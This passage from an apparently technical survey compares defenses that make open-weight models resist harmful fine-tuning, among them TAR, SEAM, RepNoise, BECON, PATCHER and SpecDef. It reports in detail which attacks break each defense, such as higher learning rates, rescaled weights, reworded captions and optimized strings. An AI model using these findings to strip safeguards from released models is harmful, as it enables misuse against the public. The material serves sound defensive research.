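TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks, the undefended model complied with 72.5 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, and the TAR version complied with 63.9 percent. One likely reason is that refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

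A TAR model can still learn harmless subjects. Fine-tuning on economics raised accuracy on economics questions by 5 points and restored little of the restricted biology knowledge. But when TAR resisted an attack, the attack usually also ruined the model's general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this damage as the attacker's problem, though they warn that honest users could damage their own models in the same way if their data accidentally included some restricted material.

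### SEAM: tying harmful learning to general damage

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that tries to arrange a model's weights so that whatever makes the model better at harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else.

It does this through the directions of two gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. An attacker who takes one small step with learning rate η moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$, and the loss on harmless examples changes by roughly

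$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\; g_a\cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the harmless loss falls too, so the attacker's model remains capable. If they point in opposite directions, the harmless loss rises. Say both gradients have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, and η is 0.01. One step then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.01 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.008. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine as negative as possible:

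$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_a(\theta)\cdot g_b(\theta)}{\lVert g_a(\theta)\rVert\,\lVert g_b(\theta)\rVert}$$

A short attack might finish before the damage adds up. A second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$, addresses this by raising the model's loss on harmful answers before release, which gives the attacker further to go and so more steps in which to wreck the model. A third, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$, trains the model to answer harmful requests with refusals. The full objective is

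$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta)$$

where α and β are weights that the developer sets. Lowering the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of parameters. Wang and colleagues estimate them by shifting the weights slightly and seeing how the gradients change. When they removed $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$, attacks no longer harmed general ability, so this term does cause the self-destruction. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$, the model was close to useless before anyone had attacked it.

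The main test of SEAM used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 harmful examples and 250 training steps, at learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.0002. At the low end, the SEAM model stayed mostly harmless. At the high end, its average score on four general tests dropped from about 51 percent to below 30, which is hardly better than guessing on some of them. The paper reports similar behavior in four other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

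Before any attack, SEAM models did almost as well as the original model on the general tests, averaging 50.8 percent compared with 51.6. They also learned most harmless tasks as well as the original did. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, they scored 17.3 percent, compared with 18.8 for the original.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score ends above 10 percent while its general score stays above 30. They conclude that none of the varied attacks in their main evaluation achieved this, but one result from a separate test narrowly meets the definition. In that test, they built the defense from seven categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, the model finished with a harmfulness score of 11.7 percent and a general score of 49.7, while the undefended model scored 27.1 percent for harmfulness under the same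 attack. The lowest learning rate was the most effective for the attacker, since at higher rates the defended model's harmfulness score was 1.5 percent or less.

An attacker could add harmless data to the attack so that training repairs the model's general ability as it goes. When Wang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data, the SEAM model kept its general ability, and its harmfulness score stayed below 10 percent even with a mixture that raised the undefended model's score to 76.6. They leave to future research attacks designed to get around the trap by pursuing one harmful task while protecting the model's abilities. An attacker with a saved copy of the model also loses only one training run when the model collapses.

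### RepNoise: removing what harmful training builds on

Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers work from. A model that has learned to refuse still forms detailed representations of a harmful request, so fine-tuning only has to connect them to a different answer.

RepNoise (representation noising), a 2024 method from Rosati, Wehner and others, tries to remove this information. The developer runs harmful examples through the model and trains it to make their representations statistically hard to tell apart from random noise drawn from a bell curve. The method also raises the loss on harmful text layer by layer, a technique that SEAM borrows. An attacker would then have to rebuild the missing information as well as undo the refusals.

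Other groups have compared RepNoise with their own methods, so they have some interest in its doing badly. In the refusal test by Tamirisa and colleagues, a RepNoise version of Llama 2 complied with 74.5 percent of harmful requests after attack. It scored 6.2 out of 10 for conversation, but they give no score for the same model without RepNoise, so we can't tell how much RepNoise reduced its usefulness. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the weakness. They plotted the gradients of a RepNoise model on 100 batches of harmful text and found them scattered at random, as expected, but not well separated from the gradients on harmless text. Over many batches, the random parts largely cancel and a usable direction remains. On this account, RepNoise holds up against small attacks but fails when the attacker uses more data or a higher learning rate.

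### Curvature: making harmful training slow

While the methods so far try to control where harmful training leads, others try to slow it down by changing the shape of the loss. A loss that depends on many weights usually curves sharply in some directions and gently in others. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its largest and smallest singular values, $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$, measure the sharpest and gentlest curvature, and their ratio, $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, is the condition number, κ. When κ is high, the loss resembles a long, narrow valley, where steps short enough to avoid overshooting between the steep walls make little progress along the nearly level floor.

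Zheng and colleagues build on a standard result for a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point w\*. If $w_t$ are the weights after t steps of gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size, then

$$\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2 \le \Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t}\,\lVert w_0 - w^*\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is the most that the squared distance to the solution can be after t steps. The number of steps that halves this limit is

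$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-1/\kappa)}$$

At a condition number (κ) of 10, each step multiplies the limit by 0.9, so the limit halves within 7 steps. At 10,000, each step multiplies it by 0.9999, and halving takes 6,932 steps. Reducing the limit to 1 percent of its starting value takes 44 steps in the first case and 46,050 in the second. When κ is large, the number of steps needed grows almost in proportion to it.

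The defender wants a high condition number for the harmful task and a low one for ordinary tasks. Zheng and colleagues assume the attacker uses linear probing, which leaves most of the model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output. The defender designs the unchanged part, called the feature extractor, which determines the shape of the classifier's loss.

Suppose the feature extractor produces only two features. The harmful task has curvature 4 along the first and 1 along the second, and the ordinary task has 1 and 4, so both condition numbers are 4. Doubling the scale of the first feature multiplies the curvature along it by four. The harmful task then has curvatures of 16 and 1, which raises its condition number to 16, while the ordinary task has 4 and 4, which lowers its condition number to 1. If both tasks had started with curvatures of 4 and 1, the same change would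 have raised both condition numbers to 16. In linear models generally, no feature extractor can slow one task and speed up the other when the main directions of the two datasets line up perfectly.

With $H_{\text{H}}$ for the Hessian of the harmful task and $H_{\text{P}}$ for that of the ordinary one, the objective is

$$\min_{\omega,\theta}\;\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}(H_{\text{H}}(\theta)) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}(H_{\text{P}}(\theta)) + \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{P}},\omega,\theta)$$

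The first term pushes the condition number up for the harmful task, and the second pushes it down for the ordinary task. The third is the ordinary loss, where θ is the feature extractor and ω is the ordinary classifier.

On a linear model of house prices, the method multiplied the condition number of the "harmful" task (predicting sale prices, a harmless stand-in) by about 19 and that of the ordinary task by 0.05. The effect was smaller in two image classifiers, where recognizing car models stood in for the harmful task. The harmful task's condition number rose by a factor of 2.4 in ResNet18 and 7.9 in a vision transformer (ViT). By the formula above, the number of training steps would rise by roughly the same factors, far from the thousands in the numerical example. ResNet18's accuracy on its ordinary task fell from 68.2 to 62.4 percent, while ViT's rose by 1 point.

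Zheng and colleagues also tried a version of IMMA on the same tasks. In the linear models, it slowed ordinary learning as well as harmful learning, and in the image classifiers, it hardly worked or had the opposite effect. However, IMMA's developers designed it for image generators and for attackers who retrain more of the model.

### BECON: why a slow bound is not enough

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* objects that the formula above gives only an upper bound on the attacker's distance from the solution, so the attacker may be much closer. Take a loss with two weights, $L = \tfrac12(10{,}000\,x^2 + y^2)$, which has a condition number of 10,000. With a step size of 1/10,000, an attacker who starts at x = 1, y = 0 reaches the lowest point in a single step, although the bound would allow 6,932 steps just to halve the squared distance. The attacker only has to move along x, the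 steep direction, where the gradient is large enough for one step to cover the whole distance.

The paper therefore adds a lower bound that limits how fast training can go. The bound depends on both the condition number and the size of the gradients the attacker encounters, since large gradients allow fast progress regardless of the condition number. To guarantee slow training, the defender would have to make the harmful loss both ill-conditioned and nearly flat around the released weights. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and an attacker who uses plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step, and neither assumption holds for language models in practice.

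BECON, the method that follows from this analysis, has the objective

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}}(\theta) + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{cn-min}}(\theta) - \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{cn-max}}(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is ordinary training on refusals. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}}$, the developer simulates one small attack step of fixed length and penalizes any drop in the harmful loss, which flattens the loss surface in the direction an attacker would take first. The other two terms change the condition number. Computing the true curvature of a large model is impractical, so the developer splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups, computes a gradient for each, and uses the squared lengths of the shortest and longest to approximate $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$. Training then shrinks the shortest gradient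 and lengthens the longest. Lengthening a gradient works somewhat against the flat surface that the plateau term is meant to create.

Flatness appears to account for most of the protection. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, ordinary safety training left 23.9 percent of answers harmful. Adding only the condition-number terms reduced this to 20.1 percent, adding only the plateau term reduced it to 10.4 percent, and adding both reduced it to 3.7 percent.

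For the open-weight case, BECON's developers used LoRA to fine-tune the same kind of model on harmful data alone, and compared BECON with TAR and RepNoise. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after different lengths of training.

| Method | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
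| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON did best against short attacks and RepNoise against medium-length ones, but after 100 epochs all three methods were within 4 points of each other. Higher learning rates had a similar effect, taking BECON from 1.0 percent at a rate of 0.00001 to 47.9 percent at 0.0001 and about 54 percent at higher rates. The paper describes BECON as still resisting many of the strongest attacks, but these figures show a small advantage at best.

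BECON did better at keeping a model from relearning knowledge that a developer had already tried to remove. On the biosecurity part of WMDP, three epochs of retraining raised accuracy from 26 to 51 percent after ordinary removal, but accuracy stayed at 26 percent with BECON. When the attacker used 60 examples, accuracy reached 63 percent without BECON and 36 percent with it. These attacks were small, and the results don't show how long the protection would last.

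Immunization hardly changed the model's general knowledge, but it lowered its score on a school science test from 76.3 to 71.7 percent and on an everyday reasoning test from 59.0 to 55.3 percent. The immunized model also learned school mathematics less well, reaching 16.0 percent instead of 18.2.

### What each method assumes about the attacker

All six methods, IMMA included, have the developer choose an approximation of the attacker's training, and the approximations differ a good deal.

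| Method | What the developer simulates or computes | What has to be true of the attacker's training |
|---|---|---|
| IMMA | Fine-tuning of an image generator on one concept | It follows a course similar to the simulated fine-tuning |
| TAR | Sampled fine-tuning runs of 64 steps | Its data, learning rate and type of fine-tuning resemble the samples, and it stops after some hundreds of steps |
| SEAM | The harmful gradient at the current weights | Its gradients keep opposing the harmless ones as the weights move, and the attacker finds no way to protect general ability |
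| RepNoise | No attack, only representations of harmful text | It is too short or too gentle to rebuild the missing information |
| Condition number | The curvature of the loss for a simple classifier | It changes only the classifier, uses plain gradient descent and leaves the scale of the features alone |
| BECON | One small step, plus estimates of curvature | It starts near the released weights, with a low learning rate and few epochs |

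The choice of optimizer is a particular problem for BECON. Its theory relies on small gradients producing small steps. But AdamW, the optimizer used in BECON's own open-weight tests, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, which cancels much of the effect of small gradients.

The methods for language models also assume that the attacker trains the model to imitate harmful text. Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly limit their claims to such attacks. Li and colleagues point out that evaluations of immunization normally start the attack from the exact weights the developer released, although an attacker need not do so.

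## What happens when the attacker trains differently from what the defender simulated?

An immunized model can pass its developer's tests because it resists harmful training in general, or only because it resists the particular attack the developer simulated. To find out which, someone has to change the attack. Several groups have now done this, mostly with methods that others developed.

### One change at a time

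Li and colleagues ran the most controlled of these tests. They tested four immunization methods, changing one part of the attack at a time and keeping the rest as in the original evaluations. The methods were IMMA, the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues, MIMA (which extends IMMA to several concepts at once) and CLAMP, a 2026 method meant to withstand thousands of training steps. Most tests used Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, and the styles of five artists.

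They measured protection with the similarity gap ratio (SGR), which comes from the work on IMMA:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{U(M_{\text{prim}}) - U(M_{\text{immu}})}{U(M_{\text{prim}})} \times 100$$

$M_{\text{prim}}$ is the original model and $M_{\text{immu}}$ the immunized one. U measures how well a model does the harmful task after the attacker has trained it. For artists' styles, U is the similarity between the model's pictures and a set of reference pictures. If the attack brings the original model to a similarity of 0.80 and the immunized model to 0.60, the SGR is 25. An SGR of zero means immunization made no difference, and a negative SGR means the immunized model learned the style better than the original did. Both models go through the same changed attack.

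Even against the attack the defender had simulated, the scores were modest, with IMMA averaging 20 and CLAMP just under 30. The average combines three automatic measures of similarity that give quite different results. For Van Gogh's style, IMMA lowered one measure only from 0.83 to 0.80 but another from 0.49 to 0.35.

The defender had immunized the model using twenty pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from a prompt naming the artist. Li and colleagues replaced these with pictures from a newer generator, or kept them but used captions that described the style without naming the artist. They also altered the pixels very slightly, in a direction calculated from the immunized model's gradients, and used random noise of the same size as a control. In other tests, they kept the data the same and changed the learning rate or the starting weights. The table gives the average SGR over the five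 artists, calculated from the published scores.

| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Source of the pictures | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Pixels, by random noise | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Pixels, by calculation from the model | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Pictures, captions and calculated pixels together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Learning rate, 3 times higher | 6.8 | 20.6 |
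| Learning rate, 10 times higher | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting weights, rescaled by a factor of 10 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Each of these changes lowered the score for every artist under both methods. The largest fall from changes to the data alone was for Kelly McKernan's style under IMMA, where the three changes together lowered the score from 23.57 to -1.53. The standard deviation was 1.57, so the safer conclusion is that no protection remained, rather than that immunization had helped the attacker. Adding more changes didn't always help the attacker. For Tyler Edlin's style under IMMA, changing the captions alone lowered the score to 8.98, but the combination lowered it only to 12.91.

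Li and colleagues also found out why the captions mattered so much. Immunization had amplified the protected artist's name inside the model to 58 to 111 times its original strength, but other artists' names to only 11 to 15 times. The defense depended largely on the name, so captions without it avoided much of the defense.

The change of starting weights is a reparameterization. An attention layer, the part of the model that relates words and image regions to each other, multiplies several matrices together. Scaling some of them up by a factor and others down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, but an update of a given size then has a larger effect through some matrices and a smaller effect through others. For Thomas Kinkade's style, this rescaling lowered CLAMP's score from 30.52 to 7.01. The same rescaling did not help the original model learn the styles any better, so it worked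 by weakening the defense rather than by improving training in general.

The same check holds for the learning rate. At the higher rates, the original model's similarity scores hardly moved, while the immunized models' scores rose for every artist. MIMA's protection weakened most. Across four groups of two or three artists, its average score was 20.77 with the simulated attack, 8.20 with different captions and -5.30 with a learning rate ten times higher. At that rate, the immunized model imitated every artist in every group more closely than the original model did.

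### Where protection held up better

CLAMP kept much of its effect for McKernan's style. The score was 37.18 originally, 31.92 after the combined change to the data, and 23.76 at the highest learning rate. Rescaling the starting weights reduced the score to 16.91, so even in this favorable case, one change removed more than half of the protection.

The condition-number method had its best result on an image classifier, with recognizing 196 vehicle models standing in for the harmful task. Calculated changes to the pixels lowered the method's score from 35.58 to 26.55, which left about three quarters of the protection, a larger share than on the other datasets. But when the attacker used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the score fell to 10.09. The task was also hard even without immunization, since the unimmunized classifier identified only about 12 percent of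 the vehicles correctly.

On the same task, Li and colleagues tested a defender who lacks the attacker's data. They immunized the classifier with synthetic pictures generated from the vehicles' names, then attacked it with real photographs. The score was 6.45, compared with 35.58 against the same attack when the defender also had real photographs.

Rosati and colleagues retested IMMA independently, with mixed results. It failed to keep Van Gogh's style out of the model for even 10 epochs of fine-tuning. It did better at keeping a model from relearning nudity that a developer had erased. A detector counted 59 instances of nudity in the model's pictures after the erasure. After retraining, it counted 311 without IMMA and about 128 with it.

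### Language models and the learning rate

In an appendix, Li and colleagues applied CLAMP to three language models with between 1.5 and 2.6 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 238 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and two automatic judges rated its responses to 358 other requests. After fine-tuning on the unmodified data, the immunized models gave harmful responses to between 0.6 and 4.8 percent of these test requests. When the researchers added a short string of text, optimized against the immunized model, to each training request, the rate rose to between 60 and 82 percent. Random strings, chosen as the best of 128,000 candidates, had a much smaller effect.

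The low harmful rates with plain data are weaker evidence for CLAMP than they seem. For one of the models, the harmful rate was 1.24 percent and the SGR was 79.55, which implies that the same attack got the unprotected model to only about 6 percent, so the rehearsed attack was weak even without CLAMP. With the optimized string, the unprotected model reached 57.8 percent and the immunized one 59.8 percent. The string made the attack far more effective against both models and erased CLAMP's advantage.

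For larger language models, the clearest evidence on the effect of a single training setting comes from Rosati and colleagues, who varied the learning rate. They took versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, each protected by one of ten earlier defenses, and retrained them on the biosecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. For each learning rate, they counted the training steps until accuracy passed 60 percent, averaged over three runs. The table compares two of the ten defenses with the ordinary model and gives learning rates as multiples of the lowest one.

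| Learning rate | No defense | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 steps | 46.8% after 510 steps | 30.7% after 510 steps |
| 5 | 30 steps | 40 steps | 126 steps |
| 8 | 20 steps | 30 steps | 76 steps |
| 10 | 20 steps | 30 steps | 66 steps |
| 30 | 10 steps | 33 steps | 66 steps |

The TAR model's accuracy began at 29.0 percent, so at the lowest rate the attacker had gained almost nothing after 510 steps. A researcher who tested only that rate would have thought the defense worked. At ten times that rate, accuracy passed 60 percent after about 66 steps. At the highest rate, all ten defended models passed 60 percent. One of them, whose developers had filtered dangerous text out of its pretraining data, took 126 steps.

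TAR still slowed the attacker down. At the four higher rates, the attacker needed three to seven times as many steps as with the ordinary model, although part of that gap comes from TAR's lower starting score (the ordinary model began at 48.2 percent). Rosati and colleagues also report that optimizers using the curvature of the loss undid the earlier methods very easily.

### Repeating the published tests

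When Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR in 2024, they called it the "first method robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider." *A Few Steps Further* recounts how Qi and colleagues then tested the durability of TAR and RepNoise by repeating attacks with small variations in the random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template and fine-tuning data. These changes overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. Changing the random seed takes no skill, since it only affects things like the order of the examples.

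*A Few Steps Further* varied only the length of training. It applied six defenses, including *Vaccine*, to four open chat models, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three epochs at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than on release. The average increase was 0.372 on StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they comply with a harmful request. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

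The exception was a defense called VAA, which kept harmfulness low on one model, Zephyr, throughout the attack. In several other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which is a partial success for the defender. The test was also harder than the setting *Vaccine* was made for, in which the company runs the fine-tuning.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, testing 21 open language models against nine attacks. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that other groups had protected and published. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the search can select broken models. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59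 to 18 percent on the test when the researchers maximized harmfulness alone.

The worst attack on each of the 21 models reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The attacker hardly needed to find the best attack, since the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. The defense TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the unprotected model, but it scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the unprotected model scored about 45. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. Another defense, CRL, reduced the harm score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

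Hossain and colleagues also built seven defenses themselves on three base models, using published defaults. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The study covers only defenses that aim to preserve refusals, and mostly models of up to 8 billion parameters, though smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. In a review the study cites, Casper and others report that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best defenses last only several hundred when someone else tests them. Kuo and colleagues found that some safeguards also fail without any fine-tuning.

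### Training against more varied attackers

The obvious response is to add the new attacks to the simulation. TAR's developers did this after a change in the order of the training data defeated an early version, and it fixed that weakness. But this approach takes a lot of compute when the simulated attacks are long, because TAR runs a new attack for every update of the weights it protects.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which makes long simulated attacks cheaper by reusing them. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records δ, the total shift in its weights. They then train the original model for many updates with this same shift, so that it gives safe answers both with and without the shift added:

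$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta+\delta,\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$ contains the safe answers, and α sets how much the attacked version counts. After a while, the developer runs a new attack and repeats the process.

PATCHER's developers tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, against attackers who retrain all the weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, that the attacked model complied with, for each dataset the attacker trained on.

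| Attacker's dataset | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 92.1 | 37.1 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 97.0 | 71.4 |

In the first row, the improvement is large. The paper's summary reports reductions of 67.5, 53.4 and 54.8 percent on three sets of test requests, compared with the next best method, and all three figures come from attacks with BeaverTails. When the attacker trained on Toxic-DPO, the reduction on AdvBench was only about 6 percent. PATCHER made the simulated attack longer, and its protection still depended heavily on the data. (TAR did worse than ordinary safety training here, but a rival group ran that test.)

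The theory behind PATCHER shows both why longer simulations help and where the help stops. Training needs the gradient that would make the model safer *after* the real attack, and the developer has only an approximation of it. If $T_{\text{train}}$ is the length of the simulated attack, $T_{\text{test}}$ that of the real one and η the learning rate, the relative error σ satisfies

$$\sigma \le \eta\,\big(M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

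$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The last term, $O(\eta^2)$, is negligible when η is small. As the simulation approaches the length of the real attack, the part with $T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}$ shrinks to zero, but the part with $M_-\,T_{\text{test}}$ remains and grows with every step the attacker adds. This is an upper limit, so the true error may be smaller. However, the result assumes that the developer knows the attacker's data and learning rate, both of which the attacker can change.

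To prepare IMMA for different captions, Li and colleagues immunized the model with five prompts per artist instead of one. In their own tests against captions without the artist's name, the average score was 8.8, compared with 9.1 for the single-prompt version, so the extra variety hadn't helped. The five prompts varied in other ways, but all of them contained the artist's name, so the defender still hadn't simulated training on captions that left it out.

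In their more informative experiment with the learning rate, knowing the attacker's choice gave the defender no advantage, and CLAMP did worse with it. They ran the simulated attack at the real attacker's learning rate, which was three times the usual one. With this match, IMMA averaged 6.0 over the five artists, compared with 6.8 without it, and CLAMP averaged 14.7, compared with 20.6.

In *TamperBench*, tuning defenses helped against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defenses against an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. Tuning one of them, Booster, lowered harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. The tuned defenses also usually reduced the model's general ability less than the default versions did. After a full-strength attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or higher for every version.

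Some developers of defenses now test them against attackers who vary their training settings. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tried four learning rates against a model with "locked" weights. At moderate rates, the locked model learned more slowly than the ordinary one and stopped improving at a higher loss, and the gap remained at the attacker's best rate. At the highest rate, the locked model's training broke down while the ordinary model trained normally. That is what a defender should want, and the opposite of what happened to TAR. But the method's own developers ran the test, and they varied only the learning rate.

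*DETER* (2026), which describes a defense applied during pretraining, scores each model at the learning rate that lets the attacker succeed soonest. The attacker also uses the optimizer from pretraining, because switching to another one weakens the attack. So a change the defender didn't expect doesn't necessarily help the attacker.

### Overfitting, or the cost of moving first?

Li and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting, a common failure in which a trained system does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. The usual fix is more varied examples. If overfitting is the whole problem, immunization should improve as developers simulate more kinds of attack. The success TAR's developers had with the order of the data gives some reason to expect this.

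Simulating a wider variety of attacks works well when new attacks come from much the same source as the simulated ones. But an attacker with open weights looks for attacks that the defense handles badly, so good performance on a typical new attack isn't enough.

The order of moves matters too. Suppose the developer of Heron, the made-up model from earlier sections, can release either of two versions, and an attacker can choose between two attacks. The figures are the shares of dangerous requests Heron answers after each attack.

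| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5% | 60% |
| Version 2 | 55% | 8% |

If the attacker had to commit first, the developer would answer A with version 1 and B with version 2, and harm would never exceed 8 percent. But the developer commits first, so the attacker answers version 1 with B and version 2 with A, and harm is at least 55 percent. In general, with θ for the released weights, $\mathcal{A}$ for the attack and h for the harm afterwards,

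$$\max_{\mathcal{A}}\min_{\theta} h(\mathcal{A}(\theta)) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\max_{\mathcal{A}} h(\mathcal{A}(\theta))$$

The left side is the harm when the attacker commits first, and the right side is the harm when the defender does. Training against varied attacks is a search for a third version, perhaps one that gives 12 percent against A and 14 percent against B. If the developer can find such a version, it loses very little by moving first. Immunization can therefore still work when the attacker moves last, but separate defenses against each attack help only if one set of weights can combine them all.

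In the learning-rate experiment by Li and colleagues, the defender knew the attacker's learning rate in advance and still didn't recover the protection. Neither overfitting nor the order of moves explains this failure. In terms of the table, the method could find no version that did well against that attack, even when it was the only attack to defend against. Retuning the rest of the method might have helped, so the result is stronger evidence against IMMA and CLAMP than against immunization in general.

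How much a defender gains from simulating varied attacks probably depends on which training choice the attacker changes. Learning rates have an upper limit because training breaks down when the steps are too large. In the evaluation of *DETER*, the attacker's best rate always lay inside the range the researchers had searched, with slower or failed attacks on both sides. A developer can simulate attacks across a range like that. The length of training has no such limit, and *A Few Steps Further* argues that a defender can't hope to out-train an attacker who sees the released weights and then decides how long to continue. Combining choices also multiplies the number of possible attacks. Five learning rates, four optimizers, six datasets and three ways of starting make 360 different attacks, even if they all run for the same length of time.

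## Can any safeguard fixed before release hold in principle?

A model with a single weight is enough to show how a safeguard can disrupt training without changing what the model does. Let θ be the weight that determines the output, and let the loss be lowest at θ = 1:

$$L = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$$

The developer stores a different number, φ, and sets θ = αφ for some constant α. Users notice nothing, because the output depends only on θ. Training adjusts φ, however, and the gradient with respect to φ is α(θ − 1). A step of size η therefore changes φ by −ηα(θ − 1) and θ by α times that amount, so the error after the step is

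$$\theta_{t+1}-1 = (1-\eta\alpha^2)(\theta_t-1)$$

With η = 0.01, the choice of α decides how training goes:

| α | Each step multiplies the error by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | The error takes 69 steps to halve |
| 10 | 0 | Training finishes in one step |
| 1,000 | −9,999 | Training diverges |

All three versions give the same output before training. A developer could release the version with α = 1,000, and anyone who trained it at a learning rate of 0.01 would wreck it. But an attacker who worked out what had happened could lower the learning rate to 0.000001, which brings the multiplier back to 0, or multiply φ by 1,000 and train θ directly.

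*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reproduces the effect on top of a language model with 160 million parameters. The researchers left the language model unchanged and trained one part of a small added component to sort news stories into four topics. Scaling down another part of the component left the released outputs identical but slowed training. At full scale, training typically passed 70 percent accuracy after one step. At a fiftieth of the scale it took 306 steps, and at smaller scales it did not reach that accuracy within 500. Raising the learning rate by the right amount would exactly restore the original course of training.

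Adjusting the learning rate works less well when a model has many weights, because one rate has to suit all of them. The first weight in the example above diverges at any rate above 0.000002. At 0.000001, it reaches its target in one step, but a second weight with α = 1 would need about 693,000 steps to halve its error. Computers also store weights with limited precision and round very small updates away, so training has no effect if the rate is too low.

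### SpecDef

SpecDef, the method that Rosati and colleagues published in February 2026, applies this idea to large networks. Every weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure the stretch. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower limit on the sharpest curvature of the loss, which in simplified form is

$$\sigma_{\max}(H) \ge c\,\sigma_{\max}(W)$$

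H is the Hessian, W is one of the model's weight matrices, and c depends on the neighboring layers and on how well their main directions line up with those of W. Unless c is close to zero, a developer who inflates the largest singular value of W increases the curvature of the loss, so the attacker has to take smaller steps.

The developer picks a few layers and multiplies the largest singular values of each by α. The developer then inserts a new layer next to each treated one to shrink the same directions by the same factor, so the model's outputs stay the same. In experiments on language models, Rosati and colleagues treated 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Scores on general tests moved by at most a point, even when α was a billion.

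The main test of SpecDef used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from which another method had removed biosecurity knowledge. Without SpecDef, retraining brought accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions above 60 percent within about 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α at 10,000, every run at all five learning rates broke down within about 13 steps on average, and accuracy ended at or below the level of guessing. A run counted as broken down when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. Another test measured whether retraining could restore nudity that a developer had erased from an image generator. Nudity appeared in about 62 of 205 pictures under IMMA and in none under SpecDef. Optimizers that use the curvature of the loss also failed once α was high enough.

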